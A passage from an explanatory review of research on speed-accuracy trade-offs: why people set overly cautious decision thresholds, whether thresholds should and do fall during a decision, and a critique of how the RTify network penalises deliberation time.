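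Taylor and colleagues compared the two arrangements in three experiments and analysed data from 341 students. They told some students to earn as many points as possible per minute and gave others no particular goal. Every group in every experiment was too cautious, although all moved towards the best threshold over the session.

Students without a goal behaved much the same in both kinds of block. In the second experiment, they averaged 0.81 seconds in timed blocks and 0.88 seconds in blocks of 40 trials, with 83% correct in both. In the first experiment, the students in timed blocks were the slower group. If students had been working out how to collect the most points, their behavior should have differed far more between the two kinds of block.

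In the third experiment, the researchers removed an extra one-second delay after errors, which made it more rewarding to respond faster, and told the students in timed blocks to ignore their errors. Both groups still took about 0.82 seconds and got about 82% right, so their thresholds were now further above the best one. Taylor and colleagues suggest that people may be fairly resistant to changing their level of caution. The students took part for course credit, and money might have influenced them more. But if they had merely wanted to finish quickly, they would have responded too fast rather than too slowly.

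### Slower tasks

If people bring a habitual level of caution to the laboratory, they should look too careful in fast tasks and about right in slower ones. Evans and colleagues tested this with 80 students, who judged moving dots at 20% coherence in 20 blocks of 60 trials. The students had to wait 0.8 seconds after a correct answer and 2.6 seconds after an error, so responding cautiously earned the most.

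The average threshold started too high, fell over the first ten blocks, and then stayed close to the best value. But most individual students were not close to optimal. When the researchers compared models for each student separately, 24 students were best described as too cautious and 24 as too hasty, with a similar share close to optimal.

In *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making*, Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues (2015) found that people decided too quickly. The team reanalysed an experiment in which seven people moved forward at a slight angle and reported whether they were heading left or right. They could use vision, their sense of balance and motion, or both. About six seconds passed between a decision and the next trial.

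The participants changed their thresholds from trial to trial depending on which senses they could use. At the highest coherence, they were less accurate with both senses than with vision alone, even though the two together supplied more evidence. With a constant threshold, more evidence should never make decisions less accurate, so they must have stopped earlier when they had both.

Participants' median reward rate was 93.7% of the best achievable, whereas guessing immediately would have lowered the reward rate by 25% to 30%. Participants received no explicit rewards, so the researchers assumed that they valued each correct answer at one unit. The result held when the researchers included a penalty for the mental effort of gathering evidence, but the figure fell to about 88% when they compared people with a model that had no bias towards either answer.

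All the participants set their thresholds too low. With six seconds between trials, they would have earned more by taking longer to decide. Drugowitsch and colleagues observe that people can reach nearly the same reward rate with "remarkably different" combinations of speed and accuracy, so a high reward rate is weak evidence that someone has found the best trade-off.

### Why are people usually too careful?

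Perhaps people care about being right, beyond what it earns them. Bogacz and colleagues express this idea by subtracting a penalty *q* for each error from the reward rate:

modified reward rate = (1 − ER − *q* × ER) / (DT + *D*total)

If *q* is 0, this is the ordinary reward rate without an extra delay after errors. If *q* is 0.5, an error feels half as bad as a correct answer feels good. Even this fairly mild dislike of errors is enough to make someone look much too slow. In the worked example, it raises the best decision time from 0.37 to about 0.69 seconds, lowers the error rate from 21% to 13%, and reduces earnings by less than 3%. Lowering the time cost λ from 0.33 to 0.20 errors per second has the same effect.

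Bogacz and colleagues fitted *q* to their data and got 0.14 for the top 30% of earners, 0.49 for the middle 60% and 0.98 for the bottom 10%. The modified curve fitted the lower groups far better than the ordinary one. But *q*, like λ, is a free parameter, so the formula can fail only when one value of *q* has to fit several conditions at once. It partly failed for the bottom group, predicting that the longest decisions would occur at a higher error rate than they did. An alternative formula, which subtracts a weighted error rate from the reward rate, made this group's data 43 times more likely. Being able to choose between the two formulas gives the researcher still more freedom to fit the data.

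If the accuracy explanation is right and *q* represents a lasting preference, *q* should persist with practice. In the experiment by Balci and colleagues, it declined over the sessions until it was not significantly different from zero at the higher coherences. People may have cared less about errors once they were used to making them. But *q* may also have included the effect of some other cause of caution that practice removes.

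Another possible cause is that people misjudge time. To maximise rewards per second, they need some idea of how long the waits are. People who are unsure may hedge by aiming above the best threshold, because being too cautious loses less reward than being too hasty. This hedging, rather than the uncertainty itself, would make them slow.

Zacksenhouse, Bogacz and Holmes developed a version of this idea in which people choose the threshold with the best guaranteed reward rate, given a presumed range of error in their estimate of the wait. Bogacz and colleagues report that it fitted their data slightly better than a model with a weight on accuracy. The presumed range of error is another free parameter, so the slightly better fit is only weak evidence. This explanation does have the advantage that researchers can measure a person's sense of time separately.

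Balci and colleagues asked their participants to reproduce intervals of one, two, four and eight seconds. People whose attempts at one second varied more were further from the optimal performance curve, and this variability alone accounted for 45% of the differences between people in that distance. The result is notable because the timing task involved no decisions about dots. The average wait in the dot task was also one second, and performance on the longer intervals did not predict distance from the curve. With 17 people, the 45% is only a rough estimate.

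In the same analysis, timing variability and *q* together accounted for 88% of the differences. This is weak evidence for the accuracy explanation, because the researchers had calculated *q* from the same deviations that *q* was supposed to explain.

Hedging also predicts that people should err on the slow side, but all seven people in the study by Drugowitsch and colleagues erred on the fast side, as did many of the students tested by Evans and colleagues. Balci and colleagues note that the asymmetry in rewards is greatest when the evidence is strong, so people should hedge most on easy tasks. But in their data, and in those of Bogacz and colleagues, people were closest to the best threshold on easy tasks. Hedging may contribute to excess caution in some experiments, but it can't be the general explanation.

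People might also slow down at first in order to learn. Looking at a stimulus for longer loses some reward now but may improve later decisions. *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* (2023) reports that rats' reaction times depended on how much they could still gain from learning. The rats came close to maximising total reward over the learning period, even though responding faster would have earned more at the start.

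Unlike a fixed taste for accuracy, this explanation predicts that caution should fade as learning finishes and should be greater when there is more to learn. The people trained by Balci and colleagues fit the first prediction, since their thresholds fell while their drift rates rose. But almost any explanation that involves practice would predict the same decline, and Taylor and colleagues warn that boredom or fatigue could also lower thresholds. Boredom does not easily explain why the trained participants stopped speeding up once they reached the curve, when they could physically have responded faster. A convincing test in people would have to vary how much they can still learn, as the rat study did.

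Drugowitsch and colleagues propose a simpler account based on incomplete learning. If people adjust their thresholds in small steps towards higher reward, they will approach the best threshold quickly where the reward rate changes steeply with the threshold, and slowly where it is nearly flat. When they stop adjusting, their thresholds should be furthest from the best values in the conditions where this reduces reward least. The data showed this pattern. Thresholds were mostly close to the best values in trials that involved the sense of motion, where the threshold strongly affected the reward rate, and often far from them in trials with vision alone, where it had little effect.

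When learning is incomplete, whether people end up too slow or too fast depends on how cautious they were at the start. If most people start with a moderate level of caution, they will remain too slow in rapid tasks and too fast in very slow ones, which is roughly what the experiments have found. Why people start with the level of caution they do is still unexplained. One possibility is that people rarely face a new decision every second or two in ordinary life, so a level of caution that suits daily life is too high for the laboratory.

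Bogacz and colleagues mention a few other possibilities. People may prefer a reward now to the same reward later, and so take more care over the current trial. Modelling this requires a discount rate, which would have to be steep to matter over a few seconds, particularly for people collecting cents towards a later payment. People may also dislike guessing, or switch to another strategy when a task is hard. One participant reported roughly counting the asterisks row by row, and took up to 9.1 seconds over a decision. Such cases raise average caution but aren't evidence of how people set a threshold.

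### When people come close to the optimum

The pace of the task goes a long way towards predicting the direction of people's mistakes:

| Experiment | Wait after a correct answer | Wait after an error | Thresholds compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starns and Ratcliff, 2012 | 0.4 s | 0.4 s | Mostly too high, always so for older adults |
| Evans and Brown, 2017 | 0.4 s | 0.9 s | Too high, but close with advice |
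| Taylor and colleagues, third experiment | 1 s | 1 s | Too high |
| Balci and colleagues | 1 s | 1 s | Close after practice, except on the hardest blocks |
| Taylor and colleagues, first two experiments | 1 s | 2 s | Too high |
| Bogacz and colleagues | 0.5–2 s | 0.5–2 s | Too high on average, close for top earners |
| Evans and colleagues | 0.8 s | 2.6 s | About right on average |
| Drugowitsch and colleagues | about 6 s | about 6 s | Too low |

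These experiments differ in their stimuli, payments and amount of practice as well as their waits, so the table is only suggestive. The people who judged asterisks for Bogacz and colleagues were still too cautious with a two-second wait. But the same researchers also varied the wait within each person, and the excess caution was again clearest when the waits were short; people adapt to the pace, but not by enough.

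In fast tasks with reasonably clear evidence, practice and advice bring people closer to the speed that earns the most. In a typical laboratory task, a network that maximised reward rate would usually answer faster than people without practice and advice.

All of these comparisons also use the best fixed threshold as the standard. *Of monkeys and men* points out that a threshold that changes during the decision may earn more, though perhaps only slightly, so it is unclear how close people come to the best policy overall.

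## Should the standard of evidence fall as a decision drags on, and does it?

A fixed evidence threshold is the best policy when every decision is equally hard. When easy and hard decisions are mixed and look alike at the start, one that is still open after a long time is probably hard. Waiting longer would then add little accuracy, so the best threshold often falls as time passes.

Many people lower their thresholds as a decision drags on, sometimes even when a fixed threshold would be better. But a fixed threshold also describes many human data sets well, and using one loses surprisingly little reward.

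### Stopping now or taking one more sample

Dynamic programming finds the best policy for a series of choices by working backwards from the end. Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2012) applied it to the random-dot task in *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making*. Let *g* be the probability, given everything the viewer has seen so far, that the dots are moving right. If a correct answer earns one point, answering "right" immediately is worth *g* and answering "left" is worth 1 − *g*. Watching for another short period δ costs *c*(*t*)δ, where *c*(*t*) is the time cost at that moment, and changes the probability to some new value *g*′. The value *V* of the viewer's position is the value of the best of these three options:

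*V*(*g*, *t*) = max { *g*, 1 − *g*, E[*V*(*g*′, *t* + δ)] − *c*(*t*)δ }

E is the average over the possible values of *g*′. The full equation is the Bellman equation for this problem. To solve it, a computer starts at a very late time when the viewer must answer, so *V* is the larger of *g* and 1 − *g*. It then calculates *V* one step earlier, and repeats this step by step back to the start. At each moment, the threshold is the probability at which answering and waiting are equally good.

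Maximising reward rate also means subtracting the lost rewards described earlier. If ρ is the best achievable reward rate, waiting subtracts a further ρδ from the value of a trial, and each answer subtracts ρ times the gap before the next trial. Because ρ depends on the policy, it isn't known in advance. The computer therefore tries different values of ρ until the value of starting a trial is exactly zero, which means that the trial earns just enough to make up for the time it takes.

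When every decision has the same known difficulty and the penalty for each second of delay is constant, the best policy is Wald's fixed threshold. When difficulty varies from one decision to the next, the viewer should settle for a lower probability of being right as time passes, falling towards one half, even if the penalty per second never changes. *Optimal policy for value-based decision-making* derives a similar policy for some choices between goods.

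Elapsed time matters here because it changes the meaning of the evidence. Suppose the drift rate varies between trials along a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ², and the noise is 1. If the running total is *y* at time *t*, the probability that "right" is correct is

*g* = Φ( *y* / √(*t* + 1/σ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The same total gives a probability closer to one half when it has taken longer to build up, because a slow build-up suggests a low drift rate.

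### A mixture of easy and unsolvable trials

Suppose arrows appear one at a time, pointing up or down, and a player has to say whether a reward lies above or below. On half the trials, each arrow points towards the reward 70% of the time. On the other half, the arrows are random, and no cue marks which kind of trial it is. A correct answer earns one point, and each arrow deducts 0.01 points.

An up arrow and a down arrow cancel out as evidence about the reward, but each such pair reduces the odds of a solvable trial by 16%. If the first three arrows all point up, the trial has a 60% chance of being solvable, and answering "up" is correct 75% of the time. If up leads by three after 15 arrows, those figures are only 34% and 65%.

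Working backwards through the Bellman equation gives the following policy:

| Arrows seen | Lead needed to answer | Accuracy of these answers on solvable trials |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 | 3 | 93% |
| 8 to 18 | 2 | 84% |
| 19 | 1 | 70% |

No trial lasts longer than 19 arrows, and because 19 is odd, one direction must be ahead by then. A player who knew that every trial was solvable should wait for a lead of four, however long it took, but should guess at once if every trial were random. When the two kinds of trial are mixed, the best required lead starts between zero and four and falls towards zero as the trial looks increasingly unsolvable.

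The best threshold can also rise. With the same penalty for each arrow, a player should wait for a lead of two if every arrow is 90% reliable and four if every arrow is 70% reliable. When the two kinds of trial are mixed, a long trial is probably a less reliable one, so the required lead should rise towards four as the trial goes on. In *Time-varying decision boundaries*, Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues (2017) prove that the best threshold for such mixtures must fall to zero if some trials contain no information, but find that it can stay level or rise if the harder trials are only moderately hard.

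This doesn't contradict the result of Drugowitsch and colleagues, who express the threshold as a probability of being right, because a larger lead on a harder trial can still leave the player less sure. For the same reason, a player who always waits for the same lead accepts lower confidence as time passes. A player who requires a smaller lead as time passes accepts even lower confidence.

### Deadlines and rising costs

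A deadline lowers the best threshold even when every trial is equally hard. If the trial has a chance *h* of ending without reward before the next sample, the value of waiting is (1 − *h*) times the expected future value, minus the penalty for the extra time. As the deadline approaches, *h* rises and waiting becomes less valuable, until at the last possible moment giving any answer is better than giving none.

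Malhotra and colleagues describe two earlier analyses of this problem. Rapoport and Burkheimer gave the decision-maker a known maximum number of observations, with a penalty for each one, and found that the best threshold fell as the observations ran out. Frazier and Yu made the deadline random. The best threshold again fell, more steeply when the deadline was earlier on average or harder to predict.

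Mixed difficulty already makes the threshold fall, and Drugowitsch and colleagues calculate that it falls faster if the penalty for waiting rises during the trial. Harder trials and shorter gaps between trials also speed up the fall. A person's falling threshold is therefore not enough to show that they are tracking difficulty, because they may be worried about running out of time or find waiting increasingly unpleasant.

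### Why late answers are less accurate

If the threshold falls, late answers rest on less evidence. For trials with the same drift rate, the earlier formula gives the accuracy of answers at time *t* if we replace the fixed threshold *A* with its value at that time, *A*(*t*). With a drift rate and noise of 1, a threshold that falls from 0.83 to 0.55 reduces accuracy from 84% for early answers to 75% for late ones. Errors make up a growing share of answers over time, so they are slower on average than correct answers.

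A model that only balances time against accuracy could therefore produce slow errors if its trials vary in difficulty. Researchers would not need to estimate any variation from human data, which the usual diffusion model requires. The fast errors that people make under time pressure would still need another explanation, because a falling threshold can only make errors slower.

To test for a falling threshold, researchers have to compare trials of equal difficulty. If they pool easy and hard trials, errors will look slower than correct responses even with a fixed threshold, because hard trials are both slower and less accurate. Within a single coherence level, a fixed threshold and a constant drift rate give the same accuracy at every reaction time.

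But the main rival explanation is Ratcliff's, in which the drift rate varies even between trials with the same coherence. Each coherence level then mixes trials with high and low drift rates, so late answers are less accurate even though the threshold stays constant.

The two explanations differ most in the slow tail of the reaction time distribution. A falling threshold ends long decisions sooner, while trials with a low drift rate add more slow responses. The nearly symmetrical distributions that Ditterich found in monkeys fit a falling threshold better, but the long tails typical of people are easier to explain with a threshold that is fixed or falls slowly.

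Slow errors may come from both a varying drift rate and a falling threshold. If the drift rate varies unpredictably from trial to trial, trials that look identical to the experimenter differ in difficulty for the viewer. Slow errors are then weaker evidence of a falling threshold, but the variation also gives the viewer a good reason to lower the threshold as a trial goes on.

### Inferring the time cost from behaviour

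Drugowitsch and colleagues also worked backwards, estimating the threshold from behaviour and then calculating the time cost, *c*(*t*), that would make it optimal. Under their model, if 80% of the answers given at a certain moment are correct, the viewer was 80% sure when answering. At the threshold, answering and waiting are equally good, so they could solve the Bellman equation for *c*(*t*).

They applied this method to two monkeys (2,615 and 3,534 trials) and six practised people (about 560 trials each). All had done the random-dot task with several coherence levels mixed together. The inferred time cost was roughly constant at first and then rose. The rise began after about 400 and 650 milliseconds in the two monkeys. In people the cost rose more slowly, at about a fifth of the rate in one monkey and half the rate in the other.

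The monkeys' result may have another explanation. A monkey that answered very early still had to wait until a minimum time for its juice, so it gained nothing by rushing, and the inferred cost began to climb near that minimum. The researchers reply that the cost also rose in people, who had no such minimum.

A model with a flexible threshold fitted all eight individuals better than one with a fixed threshold, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. However, the fixed-threshold model was the simple three-parameter version, in which the drift rate depends only on coherence, so it cannot produce errors that are slower than correct responses at the same coherence level. The comparison shows that this version is inadequate, but not that a falling threshold is better than a drift rate that varies between trials.

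The method also assumes that people stop optimally, so the inferred cost is not independent evidence that they do. The earlier problem with λ was that researchers could choose one number to fit a person's speed, but here they can choose a whole curve, and many falling thresholds would look optimal under some curve. The six people received the same pay however well they did, so the researchers had to assume they were maximising reward rate. Assuming different penalties for errors did not change the general shape of the curve.

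### Urgency signals

Brain recordings offer evidence beyond fits to reaction times. In an area of the monkey brain that helps to prepare eye movements, some neurons fire faster as evidence accumulates. The monkey responds when their firing rates reach a level that is the same for every coherence and reaction time, which at first looks like a fixed threshold.

But the firing also contains an urgency signal, a component that grows with time for both possible answers, whatever the evidence. Adding the same growing amount to both totals has the same effect as lowering the threshold, because it brings both totals closer to it. Drugowitsch and colleagues predicted that this signal would not depend on coherence, because the viewer does not know the coherence when the trial begins. Recordings by Churchland and colleagues agreed with the prediction.

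The review *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making* describes a study by Hanks and colleagues in which the urgency signal rose more steeply when monkeys were under pressure to respond quickly. In *Neurocomputational mechanisms of prior-informed perceptual decision-making in humans*, Kelly, Corbett and O'Connell also found strong urgency in people, in every version of the task they tested, using models constrained by brain recordings.

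In 2009, Paul Cisek and colleagues proposed a more radical model, called urgency gating. In it, people keep only a brief, smoothed impression of the current evidence instead of adding up evidence over the whole trial. They multiply this impression by an urgency signal that grows with time, and answer when the product is large enough. On ordinary random-dot trials, where the strength of the evidence stays constant, this model is hard to distinguish from accumulation with a falling threshold.

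The models make different predictions when the evidence changes during a trial. If only recent evidence counts, evidence shown at the start should not influence a much later decision. *Early evidence affects later decisions* (Winkel, Keuken and colleagues, 2014) found that it does. *The computations that support simple decision-making* (Evans, Hawkins and colleagues, 2017) compared the two models directly, and its results also favoured the diffusion model.

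These findings count against the claim that people quickly forget earlier evidence. They don't rule out urgency, since a person can accumulate evidence over the whole trial and also require less of it as time passes.

### Fixed or falling thresholds in people

The broadest early comparison, *Revisiting the evidence for collapsing boundaries and urgency signals in perceptual decision-making* (Hawkins, Forstmann and colleagues, 2015), analysed data from humans and monkeys in three kinds of task. Fixed thresholds did better overall than falling ones, although the result depended on the task and on details such as how much practice participants had had. Malhotra and colleagues note that support for fixed thresholds was strongest in people. They also suggest that results conflict partly because experiments mix easy and hard trials in different ways, and only some mixtures call for a falling threshold.

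The same team ran a more direct test in *Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary* (Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues, 2017). They used evidence that they could count, so they did not have to infer the threshold from reaction times. Twenty-four people steered a Pacman figure to rewards at a series of forks, choosing each direction based on arrows that appeared every 200 milliseconds. As in the worked example, the arrows were 70% reliable on easy trials and random on difficult ones. Some games contained only one kind of trial, and others mixed the two without marking which was which. Players knew these probabilities in advance, and each game had a fixed duration.

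For each player, the researchers estimated the lead at which answering and waiting were equally likely, and how this lead changed during a trial. In mixed games, players lowered it by very roughly one arrow for every two they saw. The lead should fall in these games, because some trials are unsolvable. But players also lowered it in easy games, by about one arrow for every five, although a constant lead would have earned the most.

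Players also differed in which threshold fit their data better. In mixed games, a threshold that changed with time fit better for 15 of the 22 players analysed, and a fixed threshold fit better for four. In easy games, the changing threshold fit better for 13 players and the fixed one for eight. When the researchers repeated the experiment with striped patches instead of arrows, the changing threshold fit better for 18 of 22 players in mixed games and 17 in easy ones.

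The difference between easy and mixed games was less reliable when new evidence arrived every 50 milliseconds and people decided in under half a second. It was still present in one fast version of the experiment, but was not statistically significant in another, where the wait was equally long after correct and wrong answers. People may have had too little time to judge how hard a trial was, but researchers also find it harder at this speed to tell which patches came too late to influence the answer.

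In *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) tested whether people adjust a falling threshold when longer deliberation carries a greater penalty. They trained four people on random dots with six coherence levels, from 0% to 51.2%. A correct answer earned one point and an error lost one. A display showed the participants their points per minute, which they were told to maximise.

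After the first ten recorded sessions, the researchers secretly gave half of the trials a random deadline. If a person had not answered by then, the trial ended as if they had looked away from the centre of the screen. The researchers set the deadlines to cancel about 10% of trials if people carried on as before, but people sped up and lost fewer than 5%. Their reaction times fell by 34% when there was no coherent motion and by 9% at the highest coherence.

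The researchers estimated how each person's threshold changed during a decision, without assuming the shape of that change. After the deadlines began, all four thresholds were lower and fell more steeply as a decision went on. The change in threshold explained almost all of the increase in speed. Three of the four people sped up markedly in the first session with deadlines, after only 9 to 12 cancelled trials. When the deadlines stopped, three people slowed down again, but not to their original speed.

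Even before the deadlines, slower answers were less accurate at the same coherence. A falling threshold predicts this pattern, but the researchers' method assumes that the drift rate is the same on every trial of a given coherence. If the drift rate actually varies, that variation could account for some of the estimated fall. It is harder to explain the response to the hidden deadlines this way, because nothing about the dots had changed.

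Evidence from outside standard laboratory tasks is similarly mixed. *Knowing When to Move*, a 2026 review of models of behaviour in traffic, reports that a falling threshold fitted better than a fixed one when pedestrians had less and less time to cross a road. In a study of drivers turning left across traffic, only a falling threshold reproduced the pattern of reaction times. But two other studies found that people needed less evidence when an approaching car was an intermediate time away than when it was nearer or further. The threshold in these models usually depends on the closing gap rather than on how long the person has been deciding, so the models are mainly evidence about deadlines.

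Such conclusions depend heavily on the rest of the model. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* warned in 2026 that a model with the wrong decision process can make people seem to adjust their thresholds when they do not, and that the problem extends to perceptual decisions.

The best evidence that people lower their thresholds during a decision comes from tasks with countable evidence or hidden deadlines. In Malhotra and colleagues' slower games, roughly seven or eight people in ten lowered their thresholds when they should have. Over half also did so when they should not have, which suggests that many people lower their thresholds out of habit and adjust the rate to the task. In ordinary perceptual tasks, a fixed threshold often describes people at least as well as a falling one.

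### How much reward a fixed threshold loses

In the worked example, the charge of 0.01 points per arrow corresponds to a game with an arrow every 200 milliseconds and about 13 seconds between trials. In this game, a player who always waits for a lead of three earns only 0.6% less per minute than one who follows the best falling threshold. The loss is 0.8% for a constant lead of two and more than 4% for a constant lead of four, so choosing a sensible threshold height matters much more than lowering the threshold at the right rate.

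The loss is small because random arrows eventually produce the lead of three that ends a trial, even when the trial is unsolvable. This takes nine arrows on average, compared with 6.4 on a solvable trial. A player with a fixed threshold therefore wastes some time on unsolvable trials but rarely gets stuck for long.

In *A theoretical analysis of the reward rate optimality of collapsing decision criteria* (2019), Boehm, van Maanen and colleagues calculated the reward rates of fixed and changing thresholds in many environments and similarly found that they were usually about the same.

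Lowering the threshold when it should stay level also loses little reward. Malhotra and colleagues mapped the reward rate for different starting thresholds and slopes in their easy games, where a level threshold was best. Earnings dropped gradually if the threshold fell too fast, but sharply if it rose. Most players had chosen combinations that earned close to the maximum. Someone unsure of the best policy is therefore safer with a threshold that falls a little than with one that might rise.

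Kira and colleagues' four participants earned about 99% of the best possible reward rate, before and after the deadlines began. They lost as many points for an error as they gained for a correct answer, so guessing would have earned nothing on average. They must therefore have been using the evidence well. Their thresholds had noticeably different shapes, so several shapes must have earned nearly the maximum.

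Reward therefore gives people only a weak reason to learn exactly how their thresholds should change over time. The same would be true of a network trained to maximise reward, though *Signal neutrality, scalar property, and collapsing boundaries* describes a trained agent that learned a falling threshold on its own.

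## Can a time penalty alone give a network human-like reaction times?

A neural network can learn when to stop from a penalty on time, without any human data, and its reaction times then resemble people's in some respects. In *RTify*, Cheng and colleagues showed this with random dots and pictures of objects. On the dots, their network matched the most common human reaction times better than it matched their spread. On the pictures, it tended to take longer on the ones that took people longer.

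However, they penalize time more heavily when the network is confident. This pushes the network to be quick on easy decisions and slow on hard ones, so part of its resemblance to human reaction times may not come from balancing time against accuracy.

The claim that a time penalty alone can give a network human-like reaction times dates from 2024. In May of that year, *Integrating vision and decision-making models with end-to-end trainable recurrent neural networks* (Cheng, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) joined a vision network to a model of decision-making, but still fitted the result to human data. In August, a short paper, *Predicting human behavioral decisions with recurrent neural networks* (Cheng, Rodriguez and Serre, 2024), reported that human-like reaction times can emerge in a network trained to solve a task in minimal computing time. In November, *RTify* described the penalty in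 detail and reported the main tests. Goetschalckx and colleagues had avoided using human reaction times a year earlier, but they did not penalize their networks for taking more time.

In an early abstract of *RTify*, Cheng and colleagues called the result "suggestive evidence that human observers optimally balance speed and accuracy". The published abstract drops this sentence, and the paper concludes only that the result is consistent with people making a speed-accuracy trade-off.

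### From the network's state to a reaction time

Cheng and colleagues first trained a recurrent network only to give correct answers. For the random-dot task, the network had five layers of visual filters to process each frame and 4,096 memory units to carry information from one frame to the next. They trained it on dots that nearly all moved together, and then on the full range of coherences. They then froze it so that later training could change when the network stopped but not how it processed the dots.

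They then attached a small stopping module. At each step *t*, the memory units have some pattern of activity, called the hidden state *h*ₜ. The module applies a learned function *f* to the hidden state, which gives a single number, the evidence *e*ₜ. It adds up these numbers as it goes along:

Φₜ = *e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₜ

The network stops at the first step, τ, where the total Φₜ exceeds a threshold θ, and τ is the model's reaction time. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the first four pieces of evidence are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6. The total is 1.6 after three steps and 2.2 after four, so the reaction time is four steps. Training the module adjusts the threshold and the weights *w* in the function *f*.

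This resembles the diffusion model, but there is only one threshold, and the total determines only when the network answers. The answer comes from the frozen network's outputs, which the researchers combined over all the steps up to the decision. A high total therefore means that the network has enough evidence to answer, whichever way the dots are moving. In an additional experiment, the researchers used only the output at the final step, and their method still did better than the two earlier methods they compared it with.

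The threshold θ is constant, but the learned function can also produce the same effect as a falling threshold. If the hidden state reflects how much time has passed, the function can assign more evidence to later steps. The module could therefore in principle learn the kind of policy that is best when easy and hard trials are mixed.

The module could also learn to be a simple timer. If the function gave the same positive number at every step, the total would always reach the threshold after the same number of steps, and nothing in the design prevents this. So when the trained network takes longer over harder stimuli, the difference must come from what the module learned about the network's hidden states.

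The simpler August version had no running total, and the network stopped as soon as a weighted sum of its current hidden state crossed a threshold. The version in *RTify* is closer to evidence accumulation as psychologists understand it.

### Giving the stopping step a gradient

Networks learn by gradient descent. This method calculates how the loss, the quantity to be minimised, would change if each weight changed very slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It requires a useful gradient, which the stopping step does not have.

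The stopping step is a whole number, so a small change in the threshold usually doesn't change it. Suppose the evidence is 0.5 at every step and the threshold is 10. The total first exceeds the threshold at step 21, when it reaches 10.5. If the threshold is raised to 10.1, the total still first exceeds it at step 21. The gradient is therefore zero, even though the threshold does affect reaction time. At the few exact threshold values where the stopping step jumps, the gradient does not exist.

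Cheng and colleagues get around this by treating the total as if it rose in a straight line between one step and the next. The stopping time can then take any value, and it changes smoothly with the threshold and the weights:

∂τ/∂θ ≈ 1 / (Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

∂τ/∂*w* ≈ −[1 / (Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)] × ∂Φₜ/∂*w*

The denominator is the amount by which the total rose on the last step before the decision. If the evidence rises by 0.5 per step, raising the threshold by 1 delays the decision by two steps. In the example, a threshold of 11 does move the decision from step 21 to step 23. The second formula has a minus sign because a change in the weights that increases the total brings the decision forward. An increase of 0.25 would bring it forward by half a step. (The next equation in the paper has Φₜ − Φₜ as the denominator, which is always zero. This is a misprint.)

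The approximation is exact when evidence arrives at a steady rate and less reliable otherwise. If the total rises by only 0.01 on the last step, the formula predicts that raising the threshold by 1 would delay the decision by 100 steps, although the total might rise faster again on the next step.

The formula also doesn't account for earlier near misses. Suppose the total climbs to 9.9 at step 8, drops back, and passes the threshold of 10 at step 21. Lowering the threshold to 9.8 would bring the decision forward by 13 steps, but the formula predicts less than half a step. Such errors matter less if they roughly cancel out over many trials. The approximation seems to work well enough in practice, since the version of the network that Cheng and colleagues fitted to human data used it and learned to reproduce whole distributions of reaction times.

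To train the module, the researchers multiply this gradient by the rate at which the loss changes with the stopping step. They can use any loss that depends smoothly on the stopping step, whether it measures the mismatch with human reaction times or penalises time. Both versions use the same frozen network, stopping module and approximation, which makes the comparison between them unusually well controlled.

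### A penalty that grows with confidence

The version without human data minimises this loss on each trial:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × *l* × τ

Cross-entropy measures how wrong the answer is. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct answer, so it is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 0.7 when it is 50%. In the second term, τ is the stopping step, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and *l* is the logit of the correct answer, which is the raw score the network gives that answer before turning its scores into probabilities.

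Because the penalty multiplies the stopping step by the logit, a step doesn't always cost the same. The table compares it with a constant charge of λ per step:

| Logit of the correct answer | Penalty at step 50 | Penalty at step 100 | Constant charge at step 50 | Constant charge at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200λ | 400λ | 50λ | 100λ |
| 1 | 50λ | 100λ | 50λ | 100λ |
| −1 | −50λ | −100λ | 50λ | 100λ |

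The penalty for the same delay is four times as large with a logit of 4 as with a logit of 1. With a logit of −1, the penalty is negative and becomes more negative as the network waits, so delay lowers the second term of the loss. Stopping sooner can still give a lower total loss if the answer gets worse with time, because the cross-entropy then rises. Cheng and colleagues state that the penalty is larger when the network is more confident, but they do not discuss negative logits.

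In the standard theory, the penalty per second is the same however confident the decision-maker is, so a confident decision-maker stops only because more evidence would hardly help. In *RTify*, the penalty per second rises with confidence, which gives a second reason to stop.

A simple case shows how much this can matter. Suppose the logit of the correct answer starts at zero and rises by a fixed amount per step, while the logit of the wrong answer falls by the same amount. Take a constant charge of 0.01 per step, and set λ in the other penalty to 0.0034, so that both make it best to stop an easy trial at step 15. The steps with the lowest loss are then:

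| Rise in the correct logit per step | Best step with a constant charge | Best step when the logit multiplies the charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (easy) | 15 | 15 |
| 0.02 (hard) | 27 | 44 |
| 0.005 (very hard) | 0 | 87 |

With a constant time penalty, the best policy on very hard trials is to guess at once, because taking longer doesn't improve accuracy enough to justify the penalty. The theory of decisions of known difficulty gives the same result. When the penalty is multiplied by the logit, it is close to zero on hard trials, and the best stopping step keeps getting later as trials get harder. People also get slower as trials get harder, so the form of this penalty favours a human-like result.

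This example exaggerates the difference because it picks the best step for each trial as if its difficulty were known from the start, whereas the stopping module has to estimate difficulty from the hidden state as the trial goes on. When easy and hard trials are mixed, a constant time penalty also makes harder trials slower, because the evidence takes longer to build up. Multiplying by the logit therefore probably strengthens a pattern that would have appeared anyway. Cheng and colleagues don't report a version with a constant penalty, so how much the multiplication adds is unknown.

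The logit is also a poor measure of confidence, because a network's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits. With two possible answers, logits of 4 and 2 give the first answer a probability of 88%, as do logits of 1 and −1, and logits of −1 and −3. If the first answer is correct, the penalties at step 50 are 200λ, 50λ and −50λ, although the network's confidence is the same in all three cases. A negative logit doesn't mean that the network is wrong. The strength of the penalty on delay therefore depends partly on the scale of the frozen network's scores, which is unrelated to the value of time.

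Cheng and colleagues call the penalised network an ideal observer, which usually means a model that makes the best use of its information, given stated limits and penalties. The label fits only loosely. Training does search for the best stopping rule under this loss, but the loss is not a plain sum of errors and time, and the frozen network may not extract all the information in the dots.

### Who chose the strength of the penalty?

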